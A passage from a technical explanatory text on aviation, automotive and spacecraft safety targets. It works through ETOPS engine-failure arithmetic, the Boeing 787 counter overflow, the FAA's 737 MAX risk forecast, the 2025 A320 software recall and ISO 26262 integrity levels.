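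### Whether good practice produces a low failure rate

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini summarised the aviation approach unkindly, saying that the authorities required a very low failure probability, admitted that nobody could prove it, and adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification" instead. They recalled in 2011 that some people had called this a caricature, but it reflects the serious objection that nobody had shown how much following a development process reduces the failure rate.

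Littlewood and Strigini illustrated the difficulty with a simple calculation. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and one knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure the resemblance. It also assumes that somebody can tell which earlier projects succeeded. If success means a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, finding out takes the same billion hours that made testing impractical.

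Twenty years later they still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked. Engineers were using mathematical proof more often, for instance, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Some defenders of the standard drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument, saying that the authorities were right to certify software without a statistical demonstration of 10^-9 because nobody can provide one. Other engineers rejected probabilities for design faults and wanted better practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between sets of practices means judging which would lead to fewer accidents, which is a judgment about probabilities even if nobody states the numbers. That seems right. Regulators use other evidence because such a low rate can't be measured in advance, but this doesn't show that the other evidence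 is good enough.

In the same article they came closer to explaining what the process evidence is for. Developers follow good practice to avoid and remove faults, so evidence that they followed it supports a claim that the software has no faults, rather than a claim about a particular failure rate. Rushby and colleagues developed this into their theory, which they call the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in practice. The value of P still needs evidence, and they proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 compliant systems would ever fail because of a given type of error, and counting how many systems in service had never failed for that reason.

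The best evidence so far is the service record. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, which means showing that software and its specification meet the safety requirements. They say investigators have traced all the failures to requirements validation, the earlier step of checking that those requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is MCAS, the flight-control function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its developers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor.

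If the claim is correct, decades of flying have provided roughly the evidence that no test programme could have provided beforehand. At the rough traffic figures given earlier, the world's airliners fly a billion hours every seven to eleven years. A billion hours with no accident from faulty verification would put the rate of such accidents, for all the software on board combined, below about 3 × 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence.

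However, that rate is an average over many types, and it applies to a new type only to the extent that its software and development resemble those of earlier types. We also can't use the record to separate the effect of DO-178C from the effects of backup systems, pilots who cope with faults, and repairs after minor incidents, because there is no comparable fleet whose developers ignored the standard.

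The record on requirements is less reassuring. Software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement can still cause an accident, and the 10^-9 limit applies to a catastrophic condition whether the mistake was in the code or in the requirements. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of how badly a costly safety assessment can go wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says that analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong".

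For an airliner, P must therefore be the probability that neither the code nor the requirements contain a catastrophic fault. The verification record supports a high probability only for the code. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis and requirements validation harder than code verification and more prone to failure. Both depend on human skill and experience, which a count of completed objectives cannot measure.

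## Long flights and uninterrupted running: how duration changes the requirement

If one engine on a twin-engine airliner stops, the plane can fly on the other, which must keep running until the plane reaches a runway. The further the route runs from an airport, the longer that engine must last, so an engine can be reliable enough for one route but not for another. Aviation rules for flights far from an airport, called ETOPS (originally short for Extended Range Operation with Two Engine Airplanes), therefore tie the permitted rate of engine failures to the flying time to an airport. Without special approval, a US airline may not fly a twin-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at single-engine speed in still air.

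### Two engines and one diversion

Let λ be the rate at which an engine shuts down, per hour of running, and let d be the diversion time, the hours needed to reach an airport after a failure. With two engines running, first shutdowns happen at a rate of 2λ per flight hour. The chance that the other engine also stops during the diversion is very nearly λd, because λd is small. If the engines fail independently, the rate of double failures per flight hour is

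2λ × λd = 2λ²d

The risk of a twin-engine aircraft losing both engines is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of each engine's failure rate. If its engines are half as likely to fail, the aircraft can therefore fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk.

The FAA's *Appendix K*, which contains the design rules for ETOPS, sets three limits on in-flight shutdowns. Each applies to the 12-month average across all aircraft worldwide with the same airframe-engine combination. The table shows the formula's result for each limit, using five hours as an example of a diversion longer than three hours.

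| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | λ per hour | Double failures per flight hour, 2λ²d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 5 × 10^-5 | 1 × 10^-8 |
| 3 hours | 0.02 | 2 × 10^-5 | 2.4 × 10^-9 |
| 5 hours | 0.01 | 1 × 10^-5 | 1 × 10^-9 |

The calculated risk falls as diversions get longer because the limits tighten faster than the formula requires. If the limit had stayed at 0.05, a five-hour diversion would give a calculated risk of 2.5 × 10^-8. The FAA accepts a rate above 0.02 only if the manufacturer lists corrections that would bring it down to 0.02, and those corrections would reduce the two-hour figure to 1.6 × 10^-9.

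EASA sets targets for the rate at which independent failures cause a loss of all thrust. For diversions of up to three hours, the target is 3 × 10^-9 per flying hour, which is one hundredth of the fatal accident rate from all causes (about 0.3 × 10^-6). For longer diversions, EASA applies the usual 10^-9 limit for catastrophic conditions. The last two rows of the table meet these targets.

The simple formula assumes that the aircraft is d hours from an airport throughout the flight. EASA's version multiplies it by (T − d)/T, where T is the length of the flight and T − d is the time flown before the first engine fails. EASA also allows for the remaining engine running at higher power. In manufacturers' data, the shutdown rate is half the overall average in cruise and twice the average at that higher power, so these two factors cancel. For a 20-hour flight with a ten-hour diversion and λ at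 10^-5, EASA gets 10^-9 per flight hour, half the result of the simple formula.

European regulators gradually lower the permitted engine shutdown rate as diversions get longer, from 0.014 per 1,000 hours for three-hour diversions to 0.01 for ten-hour ones, the value EASA's formula gives for a 20-hour flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that extended ETOPS beyond three hours, set the rate at 0.01 for all longer diversions so that the agency would not have to reassess the engines every time a manufacturer asked for an increase. Some other system, such as cargo fire suppression, then limits how far the aircraft may go. Cargo fires start about once in ten million flight hours, and the system must suppress one for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes.

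A longer flight also raises the risk, because the first engine has more time to fail. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), an earlier proposal for the same rule, measured the risk of a route by multiplying its length by the average diversion distance and the square of the shutdown rate. If the route length and diversion distance both double, halving the shutdown rate keeps the risk of a flight the same.

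This index does not account for the number of flights. ETOPS flights grew from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate roughly halved. Halving the rate divides the risk of a double failure per hour by four, but thirty times as many flights would still raise the expected number of double failures more than sevenfold. Even with 1,000 eight-hour flights a day, always three hours from an airport and with engines at the 0.02 limit, we would expect only one independent double failure in about 140 years.

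### Causes that stop both engines

In practice, airliners have lost all thrust far more often than that. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel because it had been loaded with too little, and it glided to a landing at Gimli in Canada. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost its fuel through a leak the crew hadn't recognised and landed without power in the Azores. The FAA called both safe landings extremely lucky.

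Neither accident involved two independent engine failures, so 2λ²d does not give their likelihood. The FAA describes the loss of several engines through shared causes, cascading failures or fuel exhaustion as the biggest threat to long-range flights. In a cascading failure, losing one engine helps cause the loss of another, for example when a worn engine fails at the higher power needed to keep the aircraft flying without the first.

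Shared causes can produce more double failures than independent faults do, even if they account for only a small proportion of shutdowns. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. With λ at 10^-5, a twin has 2 × 10^-5 shutdowns per flight hour, so shared causes would stop both engines at a rate of 2 × 10^-8 per flight hour. That is twenty times the rate of independent double failures with a five-hour diversion. The proportion of shutdowns with a shared cause would also be hard to measure, because a fleet would need about 100 million engine-hours to produce 1,000 shutdowns.

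Extra engines do little to help when one cause affects them all. If failures are independent, the FAA calculates that a three-engine aircraft can have twenty times the engine shutdown rate of a twin and be just as safe (0.2 per 1,000 engine-hours, compared with 0.01). But a three-engine Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all its engines after mechanics wrongly installed a small part, a magnetic chip detector, on each. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747.

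The rules deal with these causes separately from the shutdown rate. To prevent fuel exhaustion, new ETOPS designs must warn the crew if the engines won't have enough usable fuel to reach the destination, and must do so while there is still enough to divert. The warning must account for leaks and for fuel trapped by a mistake in transferring it between tanks. Airlines must also plan for the extra fuel an aircraft burns at lower altitudes if it loses cabin pressure and has to descend.

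AviationHunt's trade guide *EDTO Maintenance Dispatch & Continued Airworthiness* cites a US rule against doing the same maintenance work on both engines during one visit. If an airline can't avoid this, a different technician can work on each engine. Using two technicians makes a repeated mistake less likely, but both can still follow the same faulty instructions. The shutdown rate doesn't show how well such precautions work.

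### How approval grows with experience

Regulators extended ETOPS in stages as engines proved reliable. The FAA allowed 75-minute diversions in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when closer airports weren't available, and the 2007 rule made longer diversions possible.

A manufacturer that relies on service experience normally needs 250,000 engine-hours before the FAA will approve a combination of aircraft and engine. That is far too few hours to measure a double-failure rate of 10^-9, but enough for a rough estimate of the shutdown rate of a single engine. At the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, there would be about five shutdowns in that period. At 0.01, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, a twin would have one engine shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights.

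Squaring the shutdown rate magnifies any error in it. Two shutdowns in 250,000 hours give a measured rate of 0.008 per 1,000 hours, which meets the 0.01 limit. But at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.025, which would make the double-failure rate about six times its value at the limit. The FAA therefore also has manufacturers investigate why engines shut down and list the corrections needed.

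Airlines have had to gain experience as well. Under the guidance that the 2007 rule replaced, an airline normally operated an aircraft for a year before receiving 120-minute approval, and for another year at 120 minutes before moving to 180. The FAA could shorten these periods if the airline had equivalent experience.

Early ETOPS, introduced with Boeing's 777, allows an aircraft to be approved without any service experience. The manufacturer has to show that it has removed the causes of problems in its earlier aircraft, and then test the new one under ETOPS conditions. The flight tests include diversions of the longest duration it wants approved. EASA also requires manufacturers to run an engine through 3,000 start-stop cycles and three simulated diversions, with its rotors unbalanced to make it vibrate.

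After approval, the FAA keeps watching the shutdown rate of the world fleet and can withdraw approval if the manufacturer's corrections don't work. The rate can be misleading for a single airline. In the FAA's example, 100 twins that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying below the 0.01 limit, but one shutdown in a fleet of ten such aircraft raises that fleet's rate for the year to 0.014. The agency says it won't revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate.

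The monitoring seems to have improved the engines too. Before ETOPS, the FAA considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower, which the agency attributed to design changes and aggressive maintenance by companies trying to keep their fleets within the limits.

### Backups that fail unnoticed

Pilots notice an engine failure almost at once, so the risk from a second failure lasts only as long as the diversion. A latent failure, which nobody has noticed, can leave an aircraft without a backup for much longer. For example, many twin-engine aircraft have an auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that can run a generator if the engines' generators fail. If this unit breaks while switched off, the crew may not find out until they need it. Where ETOPS approval depends on starting the unit in flight, the FAA requires the airline to have an in-flight start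 programme.

Suppose that a backup fails at a constant rate λ, and that mechanics check it every τ hours and repair any fault they find. At t hours after a check, the chance that it has failed is about λt. This rises from zero just after one check to λτ just before the next, so on average the backup is unavailable for a fraction

λτ / 2

of the time. If the main system fails at rate μ, the rate at which it fails with no working backup is therefore μλτ/2 per hour. As in the ETOPS formula, the result is two failure rates multiplied by the time during which the second failure matters.

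The table shows the effect of the check interval when the main system and the backup each fail at 10^-5 per hour. The last column gives the failure rate the backup would need to keep the combined rate at 10^-9.

| Hours between checks | Backup unavailable | Both lost, per hour | Backup rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% of the time | 5 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5 × 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-6 |
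| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-7 |

If an airline checks a backup system a tenth as often, the backup must fail a tenth as often to keep the same chance of an undetected failure. Aviation's limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of certain latent failures also restricts the time between checks. A backup that fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour reaches that limit 100 hours after a check.

The formula assumes that every check finds every fault. If mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours but their test can't detect one failure in ten, those hidden failures accumulate at 10^-6 per hour for as long as the part stays in service. Over 100,000 hours, they would leave the backup unavailable for an average of about 5% of the time, ten times the figure in the table. More frequent checks wouldn't find these failures and would give mechanics more opportunities to make mistakes like the one on the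 L-1011.

### The Boeing 787's 248-day counter

All these formulas use a constant failure rate, which doesn't fit a fault found in the Boeing 787. The fault couldn't occur during the first eight months of continuous running and was then certain to occur. The FAA (2015) ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power periodically, because a 787 left powered for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, which the agency warned could lead to loss of control.

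The fault was in the generator control units, the computers that manage the generators. Each had a software counter that increased while the unit was on. Computers store a counter in a fixed number of binary digits, so it has a maximum value. Trying to count past that value causes an overflow, in which the number usually wraps round to zero or to a large negative value. This can cause errors elsewhere in the program. In the 787, the overflow put the control unit into a failsafe mode, and its generator stopped supplying power.

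The period of 248 days suggests a common type of counter, a signed 32-bit integer that increases a hundred times a second. It can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, so it overflows after about 21.5 million seconds, or 248.6 days.

The 787 has six generators, four of them on its engines. According to *Boeing 787 integer overflow bug*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe that reproduces a press report, the overflow shut down all four engine generators at the same time. Each had its own control unit, but the units had identical counters, so units switched on together would reach the limit together. If four control units each failed independently at 10^-5 per hour, all four would fail in the same hour about once in 10^20 hours. With the overflow, they were certain to fail together once the power had been on for 248 days. Adding generators with the same software wouldn't have prevented this, but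 restarting the units on different days would have kept them from failing together.

Short tests couldn't have revealed the fault, however many Boeing ran. If engineers had tested 1,000 control units for 100 days each, they would have accumulated 2.4 million hours without seeing an overflow. Assuming a constant failure rate, they could have claimed with 95% confidence that it was below about 1.25 × 10^-6 per hour, and that a unit had less than a 1% chance of failing during 248 days of continuous running. Yet a single unit left on for 249 days, or about 6,000 hours, would have overflowed. For this kind of fault, the longest uninterrupted run matters more than the total hours of testing.

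Boeing found the counter overflow in laboratory testing. Airliners rarely stay powered for eight months, and every restart reset the counter, so the fleet could have flown for decades without an overflow. That record wouldn't have shown that an aircraft could safely run for longer between restarts. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software instead of periodic power-downs.

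Engineers who suspect that a counter will overflow can check quickly by starting a test with the counter close to its limit. It is harder to find an unforeseen fault that depends on something else building up during a run, such as memory that a program never releases or an AI agent's growing history of earlier steps. A test as long as the longest run permitted in service would expose such a fault if the fault depended only on running time. If a test that long isn't practical, the operator can restart the system before it runs for longer than the longest test.

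## Faults shared by a whole fleet: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320

Boeing found the 787's counter fault in a laboratory, but a fault in every 737 MAX was discovered only after one of them, Lion Air Flight 610, crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The FAA then had to forecast how many more would crash and decide whether the rest of the fleet could keep flying until Boeing corrected the fault.

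### How one sensor could bring down the aircraft

The fault was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the flight-control software. The MAX's large engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

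MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so one bad sensor could set it off. When the FAA (2020) cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly, it explained that pilots could counter MCAS with a switch, but that MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released it if the sensor was still giving a false reading. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so after several commands the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators, the control surfaces they normally use for this.

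The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should have excluded such a design. Boeing relied on pilots as the backup, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but it didn't work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing learned of this in August 2017 and postponed the fix until 2020. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and a working alert could have revealed the problem before the last flight.

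Although every MAX had the same software, crashes would happen one at a time, at a rate that depended on how often sensors gave false readings and how often crews failed to cope.

### The FAA's formula

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. On 3 December it completed an analysis of the remaining risk, using TARAM, its risk assessment method for airliners in service. In the current draft of the FAA handbook, the formula for the expected number of deaths is

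deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

- F is how often the triggering condition occurs per flight hour.
- U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day.
- Σ is the number of aircraft.
- T is the period in days.
- CP is the conditional probability that the condition leads to an unsafe outcome, such as a crash.
- FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the number of deaths divided by the number of people on board. It can exceed 1 because it includes people killed on the ground.
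- EO is the number of people exposed, which the FAA normally takes from the aircraft's capacity.

The first four terms give the expected number of triggering events, as in m = λE. For the MAX, the important part of CP was the chance that a crew would fail to respond correctly. FAA engineers used the 2011 edition of the handbook in 2018, but the equations that the National Academies reproduced from that edition multiply the same kinds of factors.

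For aircraft with fewer than 150 people on board, the FAA leaves out EO and compares the result with 0.02 instead of with 3 deaths. The two guidelines agree at 150 people, because 3 / 150 = 0.02.

Individual risk per flight hour is F × CP × FIR.

The FAA calculates fleet risk over the remaining life of the fleet, assuming nobody corrects the fault, to help determine whether a correction is necessary. It also calculates the risk over the time needed to develop and install the correction, a period it calls the control program, to help determine whether the aircraft can fly in the meantime.

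### Rebuilding the forecast of 15 crashes

The analysis predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to the Washington State newspaper The Columbian. It assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that 1% of crews would fail to respond correctly. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the life of the fleet as about 45 years, while the House committee gives 30. The difference may come from the method of counting. The draft handbook adds the remaining years of production to a retirement age of 35 years, so ten more years of production would give 45.

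These figures don't include the hours each aircraft flies or the rate of false sensor readings. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, we can work backwards from the result:

1. The fleet's exposure over 45 years is 4,800 × 3,000 × 45 = 648 million flight hours.
2. The crash rate is 15.4 / 648 million, or about 2.4 × 10^-8 per hour.
3. If 1% of false activations lead to a crash, they must occur 100 times as often, at about 2.4 × 10^-6 per hour, or once every 420,000 hours.
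4. The number of deaths per crash is 2,921 / 15.4, or about 190. The FAA allowed for five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board, which implies about 181 people on each aircraft.

With a 30-year life, both rates would be half as high again.

The rate of false activations seems plausible. Airlines began flying the MAX in May 2017 and had about 240 by the time of the Lion Air crash. If deliveries were steady, the fleet had flown roughly half a million hours, enough to expect one false activation at that rate. Two occurred, on consecutive days, both on the aircraft that crashed.

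The crash rate of 2.4 × 10^-8 per hour was about 24 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, but only a quarter of the FAA's guideline for individual risk, 10^-7 per flight hour. The expected number of deaths over the life of the fleet was almost a thousand times the guideline of 3. Someone looking only at the average passenger's risk could have concluded that the fault was tolerable.

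### Why the aircraft kept flying

An FAA review board considered the analysis on 11 December 2018. It judged that fleet risk during the control program was low enough for the MAX to keep flying until airlines had installed the new software, according to the board's form, which the U.S. House of Representatives published in a hearing record. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

Most of the 15 crashes were expected far in the future, when thousands of MAX aircraft would be flying. In early December 2018 there were only about 280. Even with deliveries continuing at the same pace, the fleet would fly about 680,000 hours by the start of July, or 0.1% of its lifetime total. The expected number of crashes in that period was therefore about 0.016, and the expected number of deaths about 3.

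That almost exactly matches the guideline. If the fleet had stayed at 280 aircraft, the figure would have been 2.2. The review board's own figure appears to be 2.01, but the table is poorly scanned.

The forecast was also proportional to the share of crews expected to fail, so an error in that share changed the forecast by the same factor. The table shows the effect of other values. Its last two columns give the time until the expected number of deaths reaches 3, first for the 280 aircraft flying in December 2018 and then for the full fleet of 4,800.

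| Crews failing to respond | Chance of a crash by July 2019 | Time to 3 expected deaths, 280 aircraft | Time to 3 expected deaths, 4,800 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 289 days | 17 days |
| 10% | 15% | 29 days | 41 hours |
| 50% | 56% | 6 days | 8 hours |

If 1% of crews failed, Boeing had time to finish the software, but if 10% failed, the expected number of deaths would have reached the guideline by early January.

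The evidence for 1% was weak. One of Boeing's test pilots had responded too slowly in a simulator, and the House committee noted that this could have caused the loss of a real aircraft. In service, one of the two crews to face a false activation had crashed. Under the current draft of the handbook, engineers should assume that a condition that has caused an accident will keep causing accidents at the demonstrated rate unless circumstances indicate otherwise.

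The FAA had reason to expect better results after the crash, because crews had since received the emergency directive. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that the 1% was the share of crews expected to fail to carry out the directive. However, the directive did not mention MCAS, and one failure in two cases was far too little evidence to estimate the share of crews who would have failed before the directive, let alone after it.

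On 10 March 2019, 97 days after the analysis, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. The MAX fleet had flown about 270,000 hours since the analysis, so the forecast implied a chance of about 0.6% of a crash in that time. If half of all crews failed, the chance would have been about 27%, more than forty times as high. The crash is therefore strong evidence that 1% was too low. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage indicated a link between the two accidents.

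### The FAA's and Boeing's defence

The U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on the analysis in December 2019. Stephen Dickson, who had become head of the FAA after the crashes, said that the agency did not consider any number of accidents acceptable and had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the forecast. He later called the predicted risk unacceptable, but said that the FAA had already begun to act on it, starting with the emergency directive. He said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS.

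The FAA forecast 15 crashes without a correction, but that doesn't mean it was willing to accept them. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that both had followed the established process.

The argument about the root cause is less convincing. Dickson acknowledged in written answers to Congress that after the Lion Air crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down. When the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided to change MCAS as the permanent remedy. Investigators did not yet have a full account of the accident, but the FAA knew enough about the fault to model it.

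Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the reliance on crews by telling committee staff that pilots are part of the system. Most airliners do depend on pilots to handle some failures. But Boeing and the FAA made similar assumptions about pilots, so the agreement between their analyses was little evidence that either was right.

The House committee could not establish which senior FAA officials had seen the forecast. Bahrami said he wasn't familiar with its details. In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

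### Criticism of the method

Congress asked the National Academies to evaluate TARAM, but the FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with their committee. The committee's 2022 report therefore criticises the method in general. According to The Columbian, the report made 13 recommendations, including guidance on uncertain inputs, research into how crews perform in unusual situations, and independent review of the analyses after significant incidents. It suggested the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's probabilistic risk analysis as a model.

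Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, gave the newspaper an example of the problem from a different analysis. He had asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to mishandle a particular failure, and their answers varied enormously. He settled on 1 in 100. The calculation then gave a precise result, but another reasonable figure could have changed it significantly.

The FAA had few people who could challenge such choices. The aviation magazine FLYING reported that the National Academies found no formal training curriculum for the method and only one recognised expert in it.

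The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a more mixed conclusion, according to a summary by the security news site HSToday. The FAA had broadly followed its own process after both accidents, but that process left a lot to engineers' judgment. The agency had also not updated its guidance in over a decade and lacked data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. Following the process therefore did not ensure a sound forecast. The FAA agreed to all seven recommendations, which included revising the handbook, training engineers and managers, and documenting how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

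### What has changed

The 2025 draft handbook recommends a sensitivity study when engineers rely on judgment, particularly if the uncertainty is high or the consequences are severe. In such a study, the engineers repeat the calculation with high and low values for one or two inputs, and the draft lists human reliability among the inputs to consider. For the MAX, this would have produced something like the table above and shown the review board that its decision depended on an estimate of crew performance.

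The draft also sets a stricter guideline of 1 expected death instead of 3 for the initial response to a catastrophic accident on a passenger flight. The MAX forecast for the period before the fix would have exceeded that guideline even with the 1% assumption.

But in the draft, the FAA still asks engineers for a best estimate and tells them not to inflate risk values to allow for uncertainty, because exaggerated risks could divert limited resources from more dangerous faults. The review board decides how much weight to give the worst plausible value.

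The MAX redesign dealt with the uncertainty more directly. MCAS now compares both sensors, and the software disables it if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and never so far that the pilots lose control. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, which removes the need to estimate what share of crews would be quick enough.

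### The Airbus A320 and the value of a quick remedy

Airbus and EASA responded to a shared fault much faster in late 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. Several people were hurt, but the aircraft landed safely. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act immediately, and EASA ordered them to correct each affected aircraft before it carried passengers again.

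The action covered about 6,000 aircraft. Most only needed the previous version of their software reinstalled, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

After the first failure, the expected number of further failures depends on how many hours the fleet flies before airlines correct the fault. At 3,000 hours a year each, 6,000 aircraft fly about 49,000 hours a day. They would have flown about 1.4 million hours in the 29 days between the incident and the announcement, and at most another 150,000 while airlines made the corrections. If the fault had remained for another 20 years, the fleet would have flown 360 million hours with it, so the correction removed more than 99% of that exposure.

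Suppose the fault would have caused one crash per 100 million hours. Without a correction, we would expect 3.6 crashes over those 20 years. With the correction, we would expect about 0.016 crashes after the first incident. Since nearly all of the exposure after that incident came before the announcement, a faster diagnosis would have reduced the risk more than a faster repair.

A large fleet will usually reveal a rare fault sooner because it accumulates hours faster, but it also leaves less time to respond. The A320 fleet flies as many hours in five or six days as the MAX fleet flew between the FAA's analysis and the second crash, so a delay that adds little risk in a new fleet can be unacceptable in a mature one. A solar storm could also raise the rate of radiation-triggered failures across many aircraft on the same day, so the average rate might understate the urgency.

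The A320 was easier to fix because airlines could reinstall software they had already used. Boeing had to develop new software for the MAX, and the FAA didn't approve the aircraft's return to service until November 2020. Grounding the MAX after the Lion Air crash would have ended the exposure at once but kept the aircraft out of service for months, whereas most A320s were ready to fly again within hours.

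Correcting a fault in service also depends on someone recognising the first failure as a warning, preferably before a fatal accident. The JetBlue incident gave Airbus that opportunity. There was a similar opportunity with the MAX the day before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew regained control of the same aircraft after a false MCAS activation. The airline flew the aircraft again the next day with the faulty sensor still installed.

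## Cars, trains and crewed spacecraft: how fleet size enters their safety targets

A small city can have more cars than the world has airliners, but the usual safety limit for a car's most critical electronics is ten times looser than the airliner limit of 10^-9 per hour. Fleet size alone therefore doesn't decide safety targets, although crewed spacecraft, which may fly only once or twice a year, do have the loosest limits of the three.

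The table uses round, illustrative fleet sizes and assumes each fleet just meets its limit. The limits for airliners, cars and trains each apply to one failure condition or function, while the spacecraft limit covers everything that could kill the crew on a mission. The last column assumes that a person spends 50 hours a year flying, 300 driving or 400 on trains, or flies one space mission.

| Fleet | Exposure per year | Limit | Expected events per year | Chance that one user meets an event in a year |
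|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 airliners, 3,000 hours each | 30 million hours | 10^-9 per hour | 0.03 | 1 in 20 million |
| 100 million cars, 300 hours each | 30 billion hours | 10^-8 per hour | 300 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10,000 trains, 4,000 hours each | 40 million hours | 10^-9 per hour | 0.04 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Crewed spacecraft, 2 missions | 2 missions | 1 in 270 per mission | 0.007 | 1 in 270 |

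The car function is expected to fail dangerously 300 times a year, and the airliner condition is expected to occur about once in 33 years. These rates differ by a factor of 10,000 because the car fleet runs for a thousand times as many hours and its allowed failure rate per hour is ten times higher. To match the airliner figure, the car function would need a failure rate of 10^-12 per hour.

### How carmakers set a safety level

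Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles. Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) has engineers list hazardous events, such as the brakes engaging by themselves on a motorway, and rate each one in three ways:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
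- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how likely a car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where it is difficult or impossible.

Each step in exposure or controllability represents a factor of ten in probability. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. If the three numbers add up to 10, which happens only with the worst combination of S3, E4 and C3, the level is D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and a lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Lohn gives an airbag that inflates without a crash as an example of level D, and a brake light failure as an example of level B.

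Exposure here means how often one vehicle is in a given situation, not the total operation of a fleet. Driving a lorry's tractor unit without its trailer, for instance, could count as E2, a low probability. According to *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014), ISO's examples can lead engineers to rate exposure too high. Engineers can also rate it too low by splitting a common situation into many rare ones, such as braking on a wet bend at night. ISO tells them to group similar situations to prevent this.

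ISO excludes fleet size from the rating: "The number of vehicles equipped with the item shall not be considered". Engineers must assume that every vehicle has the item. Otherwise a manufacturer could claim that a dangerous fault in an optional extra mattered less because few customers bought it, and those customers would face a higher risk than everybody else.

The exclusion protects individual drivers, but it also prevents engineers from using the number of cars with a function as a reason to set a stricter level for it. With the same target of 10^-8 failures per hour, and each car driven 300 hours a year, a function would fail about once in 670 years across 500 sports cars and almost every day across 100 million cars.

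### What the hardware target covers

In Part 5 of ISO 26262, the suggested target is fewer than 10^-8 dangerous hardware failures per hour for ASIL D, and fewer than 10^-7 for ASIL B and C. The target is an average over the vehicle's operating hours and applies separately to each safety goal, such as preventing unwanted braking. Engineers often write 10^-8 per hour as 10 FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. In an example from *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a ready-made control computer uses 3 of the 10 FIT, leaving 7 for the other hardware.

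The limit is flexible. If up to ten systems could each violate the same safety goal, ISO lets the manufacturer allow 10^-8 for each, so the total could reach 10^-7, or 3,000 events a year in the illustrative fleet. Manufacturers may also take their target from a trusted earlier design, or assess hardware parts one by one without calculating a total.

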